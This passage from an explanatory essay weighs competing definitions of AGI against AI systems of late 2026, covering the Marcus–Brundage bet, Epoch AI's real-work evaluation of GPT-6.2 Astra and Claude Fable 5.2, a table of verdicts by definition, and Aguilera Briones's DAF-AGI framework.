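- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code to a non-expert's instructions.
- The most accomplished people: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

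The first group is harder than it looks, because a later clarification requires the obituaries to match those in the *New York Times*.

The bet is a better-posed goal than most definitions of AGI. It specifies the tasks and the pass mark, and it limits the resources to roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel of judges decides whether a system *could* do each task within those limits, so a task doesn't count as failed just because no company has tried it. The bet allows some tailoring but rules out using ten completely separate systems, and it doesn't specify whether three would be acceptable. The judges have broad discretion, which they will need to decide questions such as whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar.

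A system that failed only at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries would complete seven tasks and miss the pass mark. To pass, it therefore has to do at least one thing that hardly any human has ever done. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and notes that Marcus had helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires only that an AI match a well-educated adult.

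The complaint is fair if the ten tasks are supposed to define AGI, but Marcus and Brundage claimed only that eight successes would be strong evidence *for* generality. Failing to get eight is much weaker evidence against it, because most people have general intelligence and would still fail.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, used the bet to challenge Brockman on the day of the launch. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He called Astra impressive and was pleased to see it build symbolic models of the games it played, which he had advocated for years. But he didn't accept success on ARC-AGI as proof of AGI, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Forrester reports that Marcus responded to Huang's announcement by saying it came with "no evidence and no definitions".

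His tally may already be out of date. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, though the suggested standard is success on all of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. OpenAI's internal model discovered that proof, which might count towards the Nobel-calibre task. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery, and how much human involvement is "little".

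### Already here, or still missing something

Blaise Agüera y Arcas's argument that AGI has arrived doesn't depend on Astra. He and Peter Norvig announced its arrival in 2023 because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He told Musser that predicting the next word well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, even though the task looks narrow. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability, and people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Chen and colleagues also argued in 2026 that AGI was already here.

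In human brains, language and reasoning are separate enough that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. He may be right, and his definition has the merit of giving a definite answer, which is that AGI arrived by 2023. But because the definition sets no level of performance, that answer is of little use to an employer or a government.

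Ben Goertzel has used Astra and thinks it still lacks a creative spark. He told Musser that it only does things he could do without it, but faster. That alone would be a strange reason to withhold the label, since a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would satisfy most definitions of AGI. His main objection is the lack of creativity, which needs a test. For example, Goertzel could list some ideas he would regard as creative before anyone asks a machine to produce others.

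Joscha Bach's objection is about sample efficiency, so no benchmark score could change his view of a model that needed much of the internet as training data.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that he was very confident there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such failure would be enough to show that Astra isn't AGI if the definition requires matching every human cognitive ability, but it would hardly matter if the definition requires only most of them.

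### Real work at Epoch AI

In the same article, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which bears on the charter's definition, covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. EconoTimes, in an October 2026 article on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, points out that OpenAI's announcement of the model gave no GDPval score. The announcement did report that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 and scored lower.

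More direct evidence came in November from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Epoch AI reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that no model met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the September model, averaged 65%.

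The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but they were 17 points apart on its work. A buyer who relied on the index would have expected no difference. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This last fault is strong evidence against calling them "highly autonomous" in the charter's sense, because a worker who can't tell that a colleague's version is better needs someone else to check the results.

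The study can't show whether AI outperforms people at *most* valuable work, because Epoch AI is one small employer with unusual tasks. A model that falls short there might still be excellent at preparing tax returns. The standard is also the one a selective employer sets for its staff, which is higher than the average person in most jobs has to meet. And it covers quality but not cost. Many firms would choose a model that does a job 82% as well as an employee for a hundredth of the cost, and the charter doesn't specify whether that counts as outperforming the employee.

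### The verdicts

The table applies the main definitions to the systems of late 2026. "Undecidable" means that the definition lacks something, such as a list of tasks or a pass mark, without which no evidence could show whether the systems meet it.

| Definition | The test it implies | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: generality at any level of skill | See whether a model can do things nobody directly trained it to do | Language models could by 2023 | Met |
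| Popular: any cognitive task a human can do | Look for one that people can do and the machine can't | No model met the staff standard on Epoch AI's tasks | Not met |
| Bach: learns better than people from less reading | Compare what the system and a person have read | Leading models train on much of the internet | Not met |
| Bennett: adapts at least as generally as a human scientist | Set it the tasks a scientist can do | Models fell short on Epoch AI's research tasks | Not met, if Epoch AI's researchers count as scientists |
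| Marcus and Brundage: strong evidence of generality | Eight of ten set tasks | Marcus knew of no successes in September | Not met by September; the bet runs to the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most valuable work | Compare it with workers across the economy | Epoch AI's study covers one employer | Untested for most work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult | Full marks in ten domains | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | Untested on the newest models |
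| ARC Prize: acquires any human skill as efficiently as a human | Measure how much experience it needs for each skill | Up to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with developers' memory features | Untested beyond games |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: adapts to exceed humans at any human task | Time how fast it learns to beat people | Scattered results on particular tasks | Untested |
| Efficient model induction | Compare its code length with people's on new streams | Games such as AutumnBench give indirect evidence | Untested |
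| Morris and colleagues: "competent AGI" | Match the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Many benchmarks, but no agreed range | Undecidable |
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | Add up rewards over all computable environments | Nobody can compute the score, and it has no pass mark | Undecidable |
| Wang: adapts with insufficient knowledge and resources | Set new tasks under time pressure | Models adapt to new games, but no level is required | Undecidable |

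A few of these verdicts are less clear-cut than they look. Forrester's headline describes AGI as arriving but "just barely competent". Someone who applied Morris and colleagues' definition using a list of desk tasks might well agree, but someone using an equally sensible list with more long projects could find that the same models fail.

### Why the same facts give different verdicts

All sides accept that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize treats the score as direct but insufficient evidence about learning. Under the charter, the score is almost irrelevant because playing games with coloured grids makes up very little paid work. It doesn't affect Agüera y Arcas's answer, since he had concluded three years earlier that AGI already existed. Bach would want to know what Astra had been trained on before it played.

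Some of the other differences come from small words in the definitions. Epoch AI's results refute a claim about "any" cognitive task, but leave open a claim about "most" work. They would also leave open a claim about what AI can do after a month's practice at the same tasks, which is closer to what Goldfeder and colleagues have in mind.

People also disagree about which system they are judging. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own visible notes. Hendrycks and colleagues would be wary of crediting the higher score to the model's memory. They test abilities separately, in part so that a system can't solve a general task by working around an ability it lacks. An employer would accept the workaround if the work got done.

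Aguilera Briones's DAF-AGI framework, published in June 2026, scores definitions of AGI rather than AI systems, so that people can compare definitions before applying them. One part rates each definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. The other is an audit that covers who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it. Aguilera Briones designed the framework for those who have to use a definition somebody else wrote, such as a government deciding whether a law about AGI now applies.

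The audit is the more useful part in a case like Huang's. A company that profits from a definition may still have chosen a good one, but Aguilera Briones compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. OpenAI's charter would raise the same concern, since OpenAI wrote the definition and sells the systems. The scores need more care because a definition can be easy to apply and still measure the wrong thing, as the $100 billion profit test did. Aguilera Briones also acknowledges that the criteria reflect a particular view of what public decisions require.

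DAF-AGI groups definitions by what each counts as an achievement, such as performing tasks, replacing workers or learning efficiently. This helps explain the appeal of the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim combines a demanding comparison, the well-educated adult, with a lenient measure, "many tasks", which can leave out the hard ones. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition uses a similar comparison but requires the system to match that adult across all ten domains. A model that beat every graduate at algebra, spelling and history but forgot each conversation overnight would satisfy the claim but not the definition.

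Aguilera Briones doubts that better AI will end the argument. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts, such as "art" and "democracy", essentially contested, because people use them to praise as well as to describe, and so keep disagreeing however much they learn about the facts. "Intelligence" resembles these concepts in some ways, and Goertzel's missing spark may be an example of this.

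But the comparison explains only part of the table. Five of its thirteen verdicts are "untested", and further testing could resolve much of that uncertainty even if people disagree about what deserves praise. OpenAI could publish a GDPval score for its newest model, and anyone with access to that model could test it on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. If it still scored zero for long-term memory storage, Brockman would need a different definition to support his belief that AGI has arrived.
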